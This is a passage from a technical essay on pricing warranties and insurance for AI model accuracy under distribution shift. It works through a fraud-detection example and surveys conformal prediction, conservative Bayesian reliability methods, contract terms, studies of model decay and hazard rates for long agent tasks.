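|---|---|---|
| Orders received | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Orders blocked | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Fraud cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraud cases missed | 100 | 170 |
| Vendor owes | $0 | $25,000 |

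Suppose the vendor monitors the orders and the model's scores for signs of trouble, such as changes in the average order size, the share of foreign orders, or the model's confidence. All of these are identical in the two worlds, so the monitor raises alarms equally often in both. If it raises a false alarm in 5% of months in World A, it detects the failure in only 5% of months in World B. Making it more sensitive raises both rates equally. More computing power or more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the worlds differ only in the correct answers, which the monitor doesn't see.

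In Ben-David's bound, D is zero because the input distribution hasn't changed, and the worlds differ only in λ.

Real changes are rarely this well hidden. A wave of hijacked accounts would probably produce more small repeat orders than usual, which a monitor might detect. The example shows only that no monitor of this kind is guaranteed to detect every failure. Counting on such visible signs is risky with fraud, though, because thieves do better the more closely their orders resemble honest ones.

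### Whether a 12% miss rate is out of reach

The 1993 papers concern extremely low failure rates, far below a 12% miss rate. The vendor's 200 misses in 2,000 cases give a 95% upper bound of about 11.1%, which is below the 12% threshold. If the true rate is 10%, about 600 fraud cases would typically be enough to show that it is below the threshold, and the shop has 1,000 a month. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that accurate predictions were possible for many programs with modest targets. In 2011 they objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit, and explained that what can be shown depends on the claim, the confidence required and the evidence available. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

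However, their results for modest targets hold only if the failures observed in testing arise in the same way as the failures to be predicted. This requires the operational profile to stay the same, but it changes under distribution shift. Butler and Finelli remark in a footnote that a failure rate that changes over time requires even more testing, because engineers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest.

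The sceptics' arithmetic also applies to how often shifts occur, which mainly determines the price of the fraud contract. Shifts are rare enough that most records contain few of them. By the rule of three, a group of independent models would need about 30 combined years without a shift to show that the yearly chance is below 10%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. The vendor can therefore measure an ordinary month's miss rate in a few weeks, but may need decades of combined experience to choose between premiums of $28,900 and $50,500.

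The argument from two worlds is more general, and in one respect too general, because any record of the past is compatible with a world in which everything changes tomorrow. That is as true for routers as for fraud models, yet manufacturers still set reserves that usually turn out to be adequate. They can do this because they have reasons, such as knowledge of how parts wear, to think that sudden changes are uncommon. Anyone who rejects all promises that rest on assumptions has to reject ordinary warranties too. The fraud model differs because the reasons to expect stability are weak. No physical law keeps the meaning of an order stable, and some people profit from changing it.

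A warranty can also be sound without any bound on accuracy, because it promises money. If the contract capped payouts at $60,000 a year, a vendor that set aside the full amount could pay however badly the model performed. The customer could then rely on compensation up to the cap, but the sceptics are right that this gives no assurance that the model will work or any indication of next year's miss rate. Some insurers avoid the question by excluding AI losses from their policies.

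Frequent labels weaken the learning-theory argument much more. The impossibility results apply to someone who never sees labels for the new data, but the fraud vendor eventually sees many of them. Those labels make Worlds A and B easy to tell apart, since 170 misses is more than seven standard deviations above the usual 100. The vendor still can't recognize World B before the labels arrive. If they take a month and a repair takes another, the change costs about $50,000, instead of $300,000 over a full year. The vendor therefore has to insure only the time it needs to learn of the change and respond, rather than the whole term of the contract. It still has to guess how often such changes begin.

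This relief depends on how quickly outcomes become known. Suppose a lender bought a one-year warranty on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default within three years. The lender would not have a complete count of defaults for even the first month's loans until two years after the warranty ended. Early defaults would give some warning, but a change that mainly affected the third year of each loan would not show up during the warranty. The vendor would find the two worlds as hard to tell apart in practice as they are in the example.

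## The view that a guarantee can hold under stated and monitored conditions

The sceptics' results rule out a promise of accuracy under every possible change in the data, but not a narrower promise in which the contract names the changes it allows for and someone checks that the data stay within them. Car makers similarly exclude racing from their warranties. Statisticians and reliability engineers have developed several guarantees that could support such a contract for a model. Each rests on an assumption about how the data may change, and each has a drawback, usually that it requires more test data or makes the model's answers less useful.

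### Correcting for a new mix of inputs

Munich Re's researchers weighted past cases to estimate a failure rate under covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) had earlier applied the same weighting to prediction sets. In the house-price example, the range is wide enough to cover 95% of the total weight of past sales instead of 95% of their number. Tibshirani and colleagues proved that these ranges contain the true value at least as often as promised.

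They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, aiming for ranges that contained the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the ordinary method's ranges contained it 90.2% of the time when nothing had shifted. When they skewed the mix of inputs, that rate fell to 82.2%, and weighting brought it back to 90.8%.

Like Munich Re's method, the proof assumes correct weights and an unchanged relation between inputs and answers. A vendor can estimate the weights by training a second model to tell old inputs from new ones and using the odds it assigns to each case. In the wing experiment, weights estimated this way gave 91.0%. The estimate requires many new inputs but no correct answers, so a fraud vendor could make it soon after the model goes live, without waiting for disputed charges. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*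 (2024), a textbook, applies the same strategy to label shift.

Weighting has a cost in data, because a few heavily weighted cases end up determining the result. A common rule of thumb for the number of cases that remain is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The vendor's 2,000 test cases consist of 1,600 domestic orders and 400 foreign ones. If foreign fraud's share of the total doubles, each domestic case gets a weight of 0.75 and each foreign case a weight of 2. The weighted test set is then as informative as 1,600 unweighted cases, which is a small loss. The loss is much larger if a kind of fraud that supplied only 20 of the 2,000 test cases grows to 30% of the total. Each of those 20 cases then has a weight of 30, and the test set is only as informative as about 210 unweighted cases.

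Like Munich Re's estimate, the guarantee holds only on average over possible test sets. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that even without a shift, about half of large test sets give ranges that are slightly too narrow. A customer who buys one model would prefer a promise that holds for the test set actually used. Suppose the vendor wants 95% confidence that the ranges will contain the truth 95% of the time, and no kind of input has become more than four times as common. Pournaderi's formula then requires at least 1,100 test cases before the method can give any range narrower than "every possible value", while a simpler bound requires 9,600.

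Rare groups are less of a problem than they seem, as long as they stay rare. In Pournaderi's example, a group grows from 0.05% of the data to 1%, so its cases have a weight of about 21. In bounds based on the largest weight, this makes the test set effectively 21 times smaller. Pournaderi shows that the guarantee depends most on the average weight among the 5% of new cases with the highest weights. That average is 5.2 in the example, so 10,000 test cases are equivalent to about 1,900 instead of about 480.

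### Prediction sets that widen after errors

Weighting fails if the correct answers themselves change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, found a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the data change. After each prediction, the method checks whether the set contained the right answer, and it makes the next set slightly wider if it didn't or slightly narrower if it did. The rule is

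aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(a − eₜ).

Here a is the target error rate, aₜ is the setting used for prediction t, and eₜ is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how fast the method reacts. A lower aₜ gives a wider set.

Gibbs and Candès proved that after T predictions, the actual error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With a target of 10%, a starting value of 10% and their step size of 0.005, the bound is 181/T. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions, which is too loose to be much use, but only 1.8 after 10,000. The proof assumes nothing about the data, so the bound holds even if thieves choose every order.

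In a test on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, the adaptive ranges stayed close to their 90% target. Gibbs and Candès show four stocks for which ranges with a fixed setting clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae. During the 2008 financial crisis, its volatility fell outside the fixed ranges but within the adaptive ones.

This method guarantees coverage, which is how often the set contains the right answer, rather than accuracy, so it doesn't fully answer the sceptics. The proof works because aₜ can't stay below zero. Once it drops below zero, the method returns a set that contains every possible answer, which can't be wrong. With the settings above, 23 errors in a row are enough to push aₜ below zero. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), which speeds up the adjustment, relies on the same mechanism.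 Its guarantee holds as long as the sets expand or contract in response to aₜ.

For a fraud model, the possible sets are "fraud", "honest" and "fraud or honest". If thieves changed their methods so much that the model could no longer tell fraudulent orders from honest ones, it could still meet a 90% coverage target by answering "fraud or honest" for nine orders in ten. The vendor would have kept its promise, but the shop would have to check nearly every order by hand. A useful warranty would also have to guarantee narrow sets, for example a single answer for at least 95% of orders, and the theorem does not bound how often the model gives a single answer.

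Coverage can also be poor for a month even when its long-run average is on target. Gibbs and Candès gave a bound on short-term coverage as well, but it required knowing the size of the shift in advance. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes that requirement. Label delay is harder to remove, because the method needs feedback on whether each prediction set contained the true outcome. A shop that waits 90 days for disputes would be adjusting to the fraud of three months ago.

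### How large a shift a model can withstand

A buyer who cares about accuracy might prefer a statement such as "the miss rate will stay below 12% unless the data shift by more than a stated distance". Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) prove statements of this form in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*. They measure a shift by its Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the old inputs would have to move to match the new ones.

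The model must first be made less sensitive to small changes. Before each prediction, the method adds random noise to the input, so two similar inputs often look the same to the model. If the noise follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, a shift of average size ε can change accuracy by at most

erf(ε / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the normal curve. Suppose the fraud vendor adds noise with a standard deviation of $100 to the value of each order, and the model still misses 10% of fraud cases. The vendor can then certify a miss rate of at most 12% for any shift that changes the value of fraudulent orders by up to $5 on average and leaves their other inputs alone. If order values moved by $50, the formula would allow the miss rate to rise by 20 points.

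Noise of $1,000 would certify shifts of $50, but the model could then hardly tell a $40 order from a $900 one. For fraud detection, the certificate has the clear advantage of covering deliberate changes as well as accidental ones, so thieves gain little from small disguises. But it assumes that an input keeps its correct answer when it shifts, and it treats any change in that answer as an infinite distance, which excludes concept shift. Kumar and colleagues applied the method to images whose color, hue or brightness had changed, where this assumption is reasonable because dimming a picture of a cat does not change its correct label.

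It is also hard to say in advance how large a shift a contract should allow. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, start instead from the loss that a user can tolerate. They define a system's stability as the smallest shift that pushes its average loss to that threshold:

stability = smallest D(Q‖P) for which the average loss under Q is at least y.

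P is the original distribution, Q is the shifted one, y is the threshold, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

The measure can distinguish two models with the same test result. The fraud vendor's model, which is much weaker on foreign cases than on domestic ones, reaches the 12% miss threshold when the foreign share rises from 20% to 28%. Its stability against that change in mix is 0.018. Suppose a rival model misses 9% of domestic cases and 14% of foreign ones. It also misses 10% overall when the foreign share is 20%, but that share would have to reach 60% before it missed 12%, which gives a stability of 0.38. Namkoong and colleagues found a similar contrast in practice between two models trained on 2015 data to predict who uses healthcare. The models had nearly identical accuracy that year, but their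 accuracy diverged dramatically in later years.

Stability covers only shifts among kinds of cases already in the data, so a new method of theft again falls outside it. Estimating it also takes far more data when the threshold is high and losses have a long tail. Halving the error normally takes four times as much data, but for some high thresholds it could take 16 times as much. Stability also does not measure how likely the shift is, so an insurer could use it to decide which of two models should get the lower premium, but not what either premium should be.

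### Conservative Bayesian inference

To judge how likely a harmful shift is, an insurer has to combine operating records with its other beliefs about the model. Bayesian inference does this by assigning a probability to every possible failure rate before seeing the records, then updating those probabilities, known as the prior, with the records. But nobody has good grounds for assigning a probability to every possible rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that when failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the parts of the prior that someone made up.

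Conservative Bayesian inference avoids making them up. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, an early paper on the idea, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expected that expert judgment would remain necessary and looked for what can be concluded from a limited amount of it. The method has three steps, shown here for the chance that a shift that doubles the fraud model's miss rate begins in a given month. The insurer wants 95% confidence that this chance is at most 1%, or about 11% a year.

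1. The insurer states only the beliefs it can defend. Suppose experience with similar models makes it 90% confident that the monthly chance is at most 0.1%. It says nothing about how the remaining 10% is distributed.
2. It collects evidence, here n months of operation without such a shift.
3. It considers every prior that agrees with its stated belief and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the evidence.

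The worst prior turns out to be simple. It puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.1%, the highest chance that the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1%, where the claim is false but a clean record is still fairly likely. The insurer's confidence is then

0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ).

The insurer's confidence is 90% before any evidence, about 93% after 40 months, and 95% after 83 months. Without the prior belief, reaching 95% would require 298 months of failure-free testing. If the insurer had been only 10% confident at the start, the conservative method would require about 570 months. The same method produced the figures of 69 million and 476 million miles for self-driving cars in the sceptics' debate.

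Stronger evidence from before deployment therefore leads to a stronger conclusion under this method. The method can't support a claim stricter than the original belief, so no number of clean months would convince this insurer that the monthly chance is below 0.1%. It also assumes that the chance is constant and the months are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that the result is conservative only for the claim being made. An insurer that wants to know the chance of a whole year without a shift has to search for the worst prior again, since the old one may be too optimistic for that claim.

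### When the model or the customer changes

Eighty-three months is a long time for one shop to use one version of a model. Evidence from an older version or another customer would help if the insurer could determine how far it applies to the current version and customer. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, note that people who certify critical systems often make this kind of argument, under names such as "proven in use".

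Zhao and colleagues extend the method to such cases by adding one more belief, the assessor's confidence that the new version or city is no worse than the old one. The table shows their results for a self-driving car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the same calculation for a fraud model with 83 clean months.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further months without a shift |
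|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 24 |
| 80% | 170 million | 218 |

One percentage point of doubt adds two years to the evidence required. With 80% confidence, the new version needs more evidence than the old one did, because the assessor no longer has a direct 90% belief that the new version meets its goal. A vendor that retrains every few months will never collect 24 months of evidence on one version, so its case for each update has to rest on tests of that update.

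A change in the mix of cases is easier to handle, because the vendor can test each kind of case separately. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, studied systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Engineers tested the software at the Sizewell B power station with 5,000 simulated emergencies, but the real mix of emergencies may differ from the simulated one. If the software passes every test, an approximate upper bound on its failure rate is

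largest value of (share in use / number of tests) × ln(1/α),

taken over all kinds of emergency, where α is 5% for 95% confidence.

In their example, the software passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of emergency. If the real mix matches the tests, the bound is 0.001. One kind had only 6 tests because it was expected to make up 0.2% of emergencies. If it makes up 10.2% instead, the exact bound rises to 0.040, even though the software hasn't changed. The vendor can protect against such a change by running more tests before deployment. Adding 300 tests of that one kind limits the bound to about 0.0022. Adding 300 of every kind, which increases the total by half, keeps it at 0.001 as long as no kind's share rises by more than 10 percentage points.

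All these calculations depend on records that describe each failure properly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines what happens when they don't. Its example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Some logs record only that the monitor failed. This makes no difference until the monitor first fails. After one failure, an assessor who doesn't know its type concludes that a long enough clean record can restore 95% confidence.

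An assessor who knows the type of failure may reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Suppose the failure was a false alarm, and the assessor's stated beliefs allow for a good monitor never raising false alarms. Under the worst prior, this false alarm means that the monitor isn't good, and no later record can restore confidence. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error, confidence can recover, but in one case this takes about 1,000 times as much clean operation as the assessor would calculate from the less detailed log. The analysis based on that log was meant to be cautious, but omitting the type of failure made it far too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad also restrict their results to the periods between major software updates or changes of environment.

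### From assumptions to contract terms

The fraud vendor could use these results to limit the warranty to periods when the foreign share of fraud is safely below 28%, the point at which the model's overall miss rate reaches the 12% threshold. The test included only 400 foreign cases, so the miss rate for that group is uncertain. Allowing for test error in both groups, the vendor can be 95% confident that the overall miss rate will stay below 12% only up to a foreign share of about 23%. With 4,000 foreign test cases, it could raise that limit to 25%. A shop that plans to expand abroad might be willing to pay for those tests.

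Munich Re sets similar limits for generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images. It wants the evaluation to cover a single task and a clearly defined range of inputs, for example by restricting the topics and format of users' questions. An insurer that covered a general-purpose chatbot for every use would have no stable error rate to insure.

A limit on the mix of inputs is useful only if someone measures the mix, so the contract has to require a log of each order's inputs, the model version, the decision, and the correct answer once it is known. The log has to record misses and false alarms separately. The contract should also state who keeps the log and how often the parties compare it with the limits. How reliably such monitoring detects a loss of accuracy is a separate question.

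Short renewal periods limit the damage from changes that the parties to the contract did not foresee. The best interval depends on the cost of renewal and how quickly the model's performance decays, as in Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's formula. An insurer can also change the terms between renewals. Munich Re's paper, which cites work up to 2023, lists three ways to do so for applications built on another company's foundation model, a large general model that its owner may update without notice. The insurer can pause the guarantee when it expects or detects a significant decline in the underlying model, adjust the threshold to keep the risk constant, or adjust the fee to match the new risk.

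Suppose the fraud contract had the same clauses, a shift doubled the miss rate to 20% for six months, and the parties noticed at the end of the first month. The vendor would owe $40,000 for that month. The table shows what would happen in the other five months.

| Vendor's response | Payout to the shop | Extra fees | Cover that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $200,000 | $0 | Misses above 120 a month |
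| Pause | $0 | $0 | None until the model recovers |
| Raise the threshold to 22% | Almost nothing | $0 | Misses above 220 a month |
| Raise the fee to match | $200,000 | $200,000 | Misses above 120 a month |

All three adjustments leave the shop with the known loss. If the model gets worse still, the shop keeps some protection under a higher threshold or fee but has none during a pause.

The clauses make the contract much easier to price. The vendor no longer has to forecast how long a shift will last, because it pays for one month at most. Under the earlier assumptions about expenses and capital, the premium is about $13,700 if the yearly chance of a shift is 10% and $20,900 if it is 30%. Without the clauses, the premium ranged from $28,900 to $94,900.

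### A warranty that lapses when the customer needs it

A buyer could object that the lower price reflects a worse product. The shop buys a warranty mainly because the data may change, but the vendor may withdraw the warranty when that happens. In the six-month shift, the shop recovers $40,000 of the $240,000 it loses from misses above 120 a month. If the conditions excluded distribution shift, the remaining cover would be worth only about $1,200 a year.

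The contract can partly address this by requiring notice before a lapse. If the vendor had to keep paying for two months after announcing a pause, the shop would receive $120,000 and have time to find another model. At a 10% yearly chance of a shift, the premium would rise to $28,900, the same as for a three-month shift without the clauses. The announcement would also let the shop limit its losses. If it can hire people to review doubtful orders for $15,000 a month and bring misses back to 120, it avoids losing $40,000 a month and is $25,000 a month better off than if it had kept relying on the model.

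The objection is much stronger against some conditions than others. A car owner who knew the terms and chose to race can hardly complain about losing the warranty. A limit on foreign orders is similar, since the shop decides where to sell. But the shop has no control over what thieves do, and a clause that ends cover whenever fraud methods change would remove the protection it most wanted. A clause that ends cover when the vendor retrains its own model would be worse, because the vendor could then end its own obligation to pay.

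It also matters who decides that a condition has failed. Munich Re's wording allows a pause when a decline is merely expected. That is understandable when a third party controls the underlying model, but it gives the insurer a financial reason to predict a decline. A limit that both sides can check in the same log, such as 23% for the foreign share of fraud, leaves less room for dispute. But because fraud labels arrive late, neither side knows that share until months later. A limit on the foreign share of all orders would be quicker to check but less closely tied to the miss rate.

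A warranty with conditions only on the inputs doesn't always lapse when the customer needs it. In the sceptics' World B, only the correct answers differ, so every condition is met and the warranty stays in force. Once the labels reveal the extra misses, the vendor owes $25,000 a month, even though the monitor can't detect the change that caused them.

The vendor, however, still has to price the risk of concept shift. Input limits exclude the shifts that both sides can measure, but they leave concept shift covered, and excluding it too would leave the customer with little worth buying. A pause clause limits the vendor's losses from each concept shift to the months before the labels arrive, plus any notice period, but the vendor still doesn't know how many such shifts to expect in a year.

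## Whether deployed models decay at a regular rate

Router failures follow a regular pattern, so a manufacturer can forecast the number of warranty claims without knowing which routers will fail. A vendor could price a warranty on a model's accuracy in the same way if models lost accuracy at a steady pace, or if sudden shifts occurred at a steady rate.

Like other software, a model doesn't wear out. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same until someone changes them, so in ten years the fraud model would still miss the same 200 of its 2,000 test cases. Only the orders it receives change, so a model's age, unlike the running hours that measure a bearing's wear, shows only how much time its surroundings have had to change.

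Engineers can estimate a physical failure rate when they have many comparable units, a stable cause of failure and stable conditions of use. They can also run tests that speed up ageing if field records are short. Models only partly meet these conditions.

### Whether two deployments are comparable

When a vendor sells one fraud model to 100 shops, the copies are identical, but each shop has different customers and thieves. Since a model's surroundings cause its decline, the unit to compare is a model together with the data it receives.

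In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard kinds of model on each of 32 datasets, giving 128 pairs of model and dataset. The models predicted the weather in Basel, waiting times at a hospital, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. The researchers trained each model on one year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time, and divided its error on the later data by its error when new. They simulated 20,000 deployments this way. Models got worse with age in 91% of the pairs.

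The decline took several forms. In some pairs, the error grew slowly, at most linearly. In others, it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. Some models kept a fairly low typical error while the gap between their better and worse results widened. The fraud vendor pays only for bad months, so this widening would increase what it owes even if the average number of misses stayed at 100.

Knowing the dataset wasn't enough to predict how a model's accuracy would decay. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. One vendor's record is therefore weak evidence about another vendor's model, even at the same shop.

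The 91% figure is the share of pairs that got worse, and it doesn't measure how much worse they got. Vela and colleagues also chose datasets without abrupt changes, to see whether models fail even when nothing in the data looks alarming. That makes their result more worrying, but an insurer can't use it to estimate how often abrupt changes happen. And 20,000 simulated deployments provide less evidence than 20,000 routers would, because all the deployments simulated from the Basel data share the same ten or so years of weather, from 2010 to 2020.

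### How fast the surroundings change

Holzinger and Colletti measured decay over longer periods with what they call a temporal drift matrix. For each possible cutoff year, they trained a model on all the data up to that year and tested it on every year separately. The matrix has a row for each cutoff year and a column for each test year. Decay is the average score on the cutoff year minus the average score on all later years, with the sign reversed for measures where a lower score is better.

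| Task | Measure | Score at the cutoff | Decay on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling male from female students in US yearbook portraits, 1905–2013 | Accuracy | 66–93% | 7.1–13.9 points |
| Predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, 2014–2023 | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.68–1.02 | 0.043–0.128 |
| Sorting scientific papers by subject, 2000–2025 | Chance of ranking a paper on the subject above one that isn't | About 97–98% for most models | 2.7–3.4 points for most models, at most 7.3 |

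On the portraits, the models that were most accurate at the cutoff lost the most accuracy afterward. Large convolutional networks, which combine small local features of an image, fell from about 93% to 79%, while the smallest of the simplest networks fell only from 69% to 62%. A customer would still prefer the convolutional networks because they were more accurate on later portraits, but an insurer that set the threshold a fixed distance below the test result would prefer the simple network because its accuracy fell less.

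None of these figures is a yearly rate. The portrait figures average over gaps of up to a century, and the pace of decay depended heavily on the cutoff year. Convolutional networks trained on portraits up to 1944 lost 16.7 points on later ones. With a cutoff of 1978, they gained 5.3 points, at least partly because later portraits were easier to classify. Anyone who applied the decay measured from the 1944 cutoff to a model from 1978 would have predicted a loss instead of a gain. A Weibull curve for routers would have the same problem if the effect of age depended on the year of sale.

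Whether performance decays also depends on the kind of data. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models predicted text that appeared after the models' release. Performance was stable on new Wikipedia text but gradually got worse on BBC news, likely because 98% of the Wikipedia text in their sample was about historical matters, while 92% of the BBC text was about recent events. On scientific papers, the models' predictions improved sharply around March 2024. The researchers suggest this happened because people had begun to write more like chatbots.

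Some tasks do show a smooth decline over a period as short as a warranty's. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier trained on questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Without retraining, its performance declined gradually over 52 weeks. A version retrained every quarter improved clearly after each retraining and performed better overall. A vendor with a model like this could measure the decline and schedule retraining accordingly.

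### Separating events from failures

If the conditions of use aren't stable, a vendor can try to forecast the changes themselves. Hong and colleagues propose a model in which disruptive events, such as distribution shifts, bad data or attacks, arrive at rates that depend on the surroundings. Each event then causes a failure with a probability that depends on the system, for example on how well it recognizes unfamiliar inputs. The failure rate is

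failure rate = sum over kinds of event of (arrival rate × chance that the event causes a failure).

Suppose two new fraud methods reach the shop each year, each with a 15% chance of breaking the model, and a major change in shopping habits comes once every two years, with a 20% chance of breaking it. The failure rate is then 2 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4 a year.

This approach lets the vendor learn from events that did no harm. Other shops can report how often new fraud methods appear, and the vendor can replay old methods against a new model. If 6 out of 40 break it, the estimated chance that a method breaks the model is 15%, with a 95% range of about 6% to 30%. So even if the vendor knew exactly how often new fraud methods appear, those methods could cause from about 0.1 to 0.6 failures a year.

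The estimate is also probably too low, because thieves look for methods that get past the current model, so their next 40 methods won't be a random sample of the kind they used before. Hong and colleagues leave open how to model the arrival of events, which is the harder part of the problem for fraud.

The timing of failures is easier to study in self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report disengagements, which happen when the system or its backup driver decides that the driver must take over. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) models these events for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. Each car's expected number of events is its mileage multiplied by a company-wide rate that can change over time. Between December 2017 and November 2019, the rate fell for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI, and stayed just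 above 0.5 events per 1,000 miles for Zoox.

These records have a clear measure of exposure and a reasonable number of events, both of which a fraud vendor often lacks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that reanalyses the data, counts 479 disengagements. It also points out that a disengagement is not a crash. A company with cautious backup drivers could record more disengagements than a rival whose cars are more dangerous.

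The falling rates don't show how a frozen model ages, because companies improve their software during testing, a process engineers call reliability growth. Traditional models of this growth assume that engineers will eventually remove every fault, but Hong and colleagues warn that an AI system may have errors that nobody can remove. They describe an older alternative that combines two kinds of failures, one that becomes rarer over time and one that continues at a constant rate. An insurer that extrapolated a falling rate towards zero would leave out the failures that continue at a constant rate.

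### Whether a test can speed up ageing

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* summarizes a laboratory test that applies accelerated life testing to a classifier. Testing on harsher inputs can show which of two models performs better under those conditions. But converting the result into years of use, as engineers do with heat tests, requires knowing how quickly inputs will get harsher. In fraud detection, that rate depends on what new methods thieves invent.

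The conversion may be easier for AI agents that keep a memory, because part of the system itself changes with use. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark to measure this. An agent holds 50 to 200 conversations, stores information from them, and periodically answers questions about what it should remember. The tests cover ten memory systems, and the model's weights stay frozen during ordinary use.

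The benchmark distinguishes four ways for an agent to get worse:

- It loses details when it summarizes or rewrites its notes.
- Similar entries accumulate and crowd out the right one.
- A fact changes, but the agent keeps using the old version.
- Someone replaces the underlying model or reorganizes the memory, and the agent loses information it had kept.

Rewriting and crowding get worse as the memory grows, much like wear, but their pace varies widely between designs. With GPT-4o mini, an agent that managed its own notes had lost 76% of the facts by session 50, while the same design with GPT-6 Luna had lost 9%. A system that stored every conversation lost no facts, but its accuracy on facts still in memory fell by 37 points with either model because its searches increasingly returned the wrong entries.

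Gradual accumulation of stored data can also cause a sudden failure. The system that stored everything did much worse once a fact had more versions than a search could return. A vendor that tested only a few revisions to each fact would have missed this limit.

A vendor could use such a benchmark as an accelerated test by counting how many facts and revisions its customers add each month, which is far easier than predicting new fraud. But replacing the model can cause a loss that the vendor could not predict from these counts. Switching from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the newer Haiku 5.5 increased the loss of stored facts by 64 percentage points for one design that repeatedly consolidates its notes. The vendor usually chooses when to switch models, so it can test the new combination first or exclude the change from the warranty.

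### Failure during a long task

A warranty on an agent also has to allow for the length of its tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and compared their success with the time each task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports the results. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that success fell roughly as if each agent had a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time. An agent's chance of completing a task of length t is then

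2^(−t/h),

where h is its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With a half-life of 10 hours, an agent would complete 93% of one-hour tasks, 87% of two-hour tasks and 25% of 20-hour tasks. Such a pattern would make sense if a long task were a chain of small ones and any mistake ruined the whole. It would also make a warranty easy to price, because one number would give the failure rate at every length.

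The model predicts that the longest tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, the prediction was 19 minutes and the measured figure was 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But across the AI models METR tested, the tasks completed 80% of the time were only a sixth to a quarter as long as those completed half the time.

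Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, which implies that the hazard falls as a task goes on. The parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant-hazard account in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates a customer is likely to want. For an agent with a 10-hour half-life, a constant hazard gives 99% success on tasks of up to about nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives it only up to about half a minute. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the data aren't enough to show which curve is right, and Ord notes that METR's makes the task length for 99% success 20 times longer than the Weibull does.

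The apparent fall in the hazard may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose agents start 100 easy tasks, on which they have a 1% chance of failing each hour, and 100 hard ones, on which the chance is 50%. In the first hour, 51 of the 200 attempts fail, or about 26%. In the second hour, 26 of the remaining 149 fail, or about 17%. The overall hazard falls because most of the remaining attempts are on easy tasks, even though the chance of failure on each task hasn't changed. An insurer that pooled records from strong and weak models could wrongly conclude, for the same reason, that models become safer with age.

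Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao proved that curves like METR's can't rule out a hazard that rises during each task. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information because they share its difficulty. Using them, Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the hazard falls during a task. But this analysis assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own.

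Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic and found it false. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of a 24-step task, but in only 573 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model's success rate on the first 48 steps fell by about 32 percentage points when the task grew to 96 steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A vendor therefore can't calculate the failure rate on long tasks by multiplying results from short ones.

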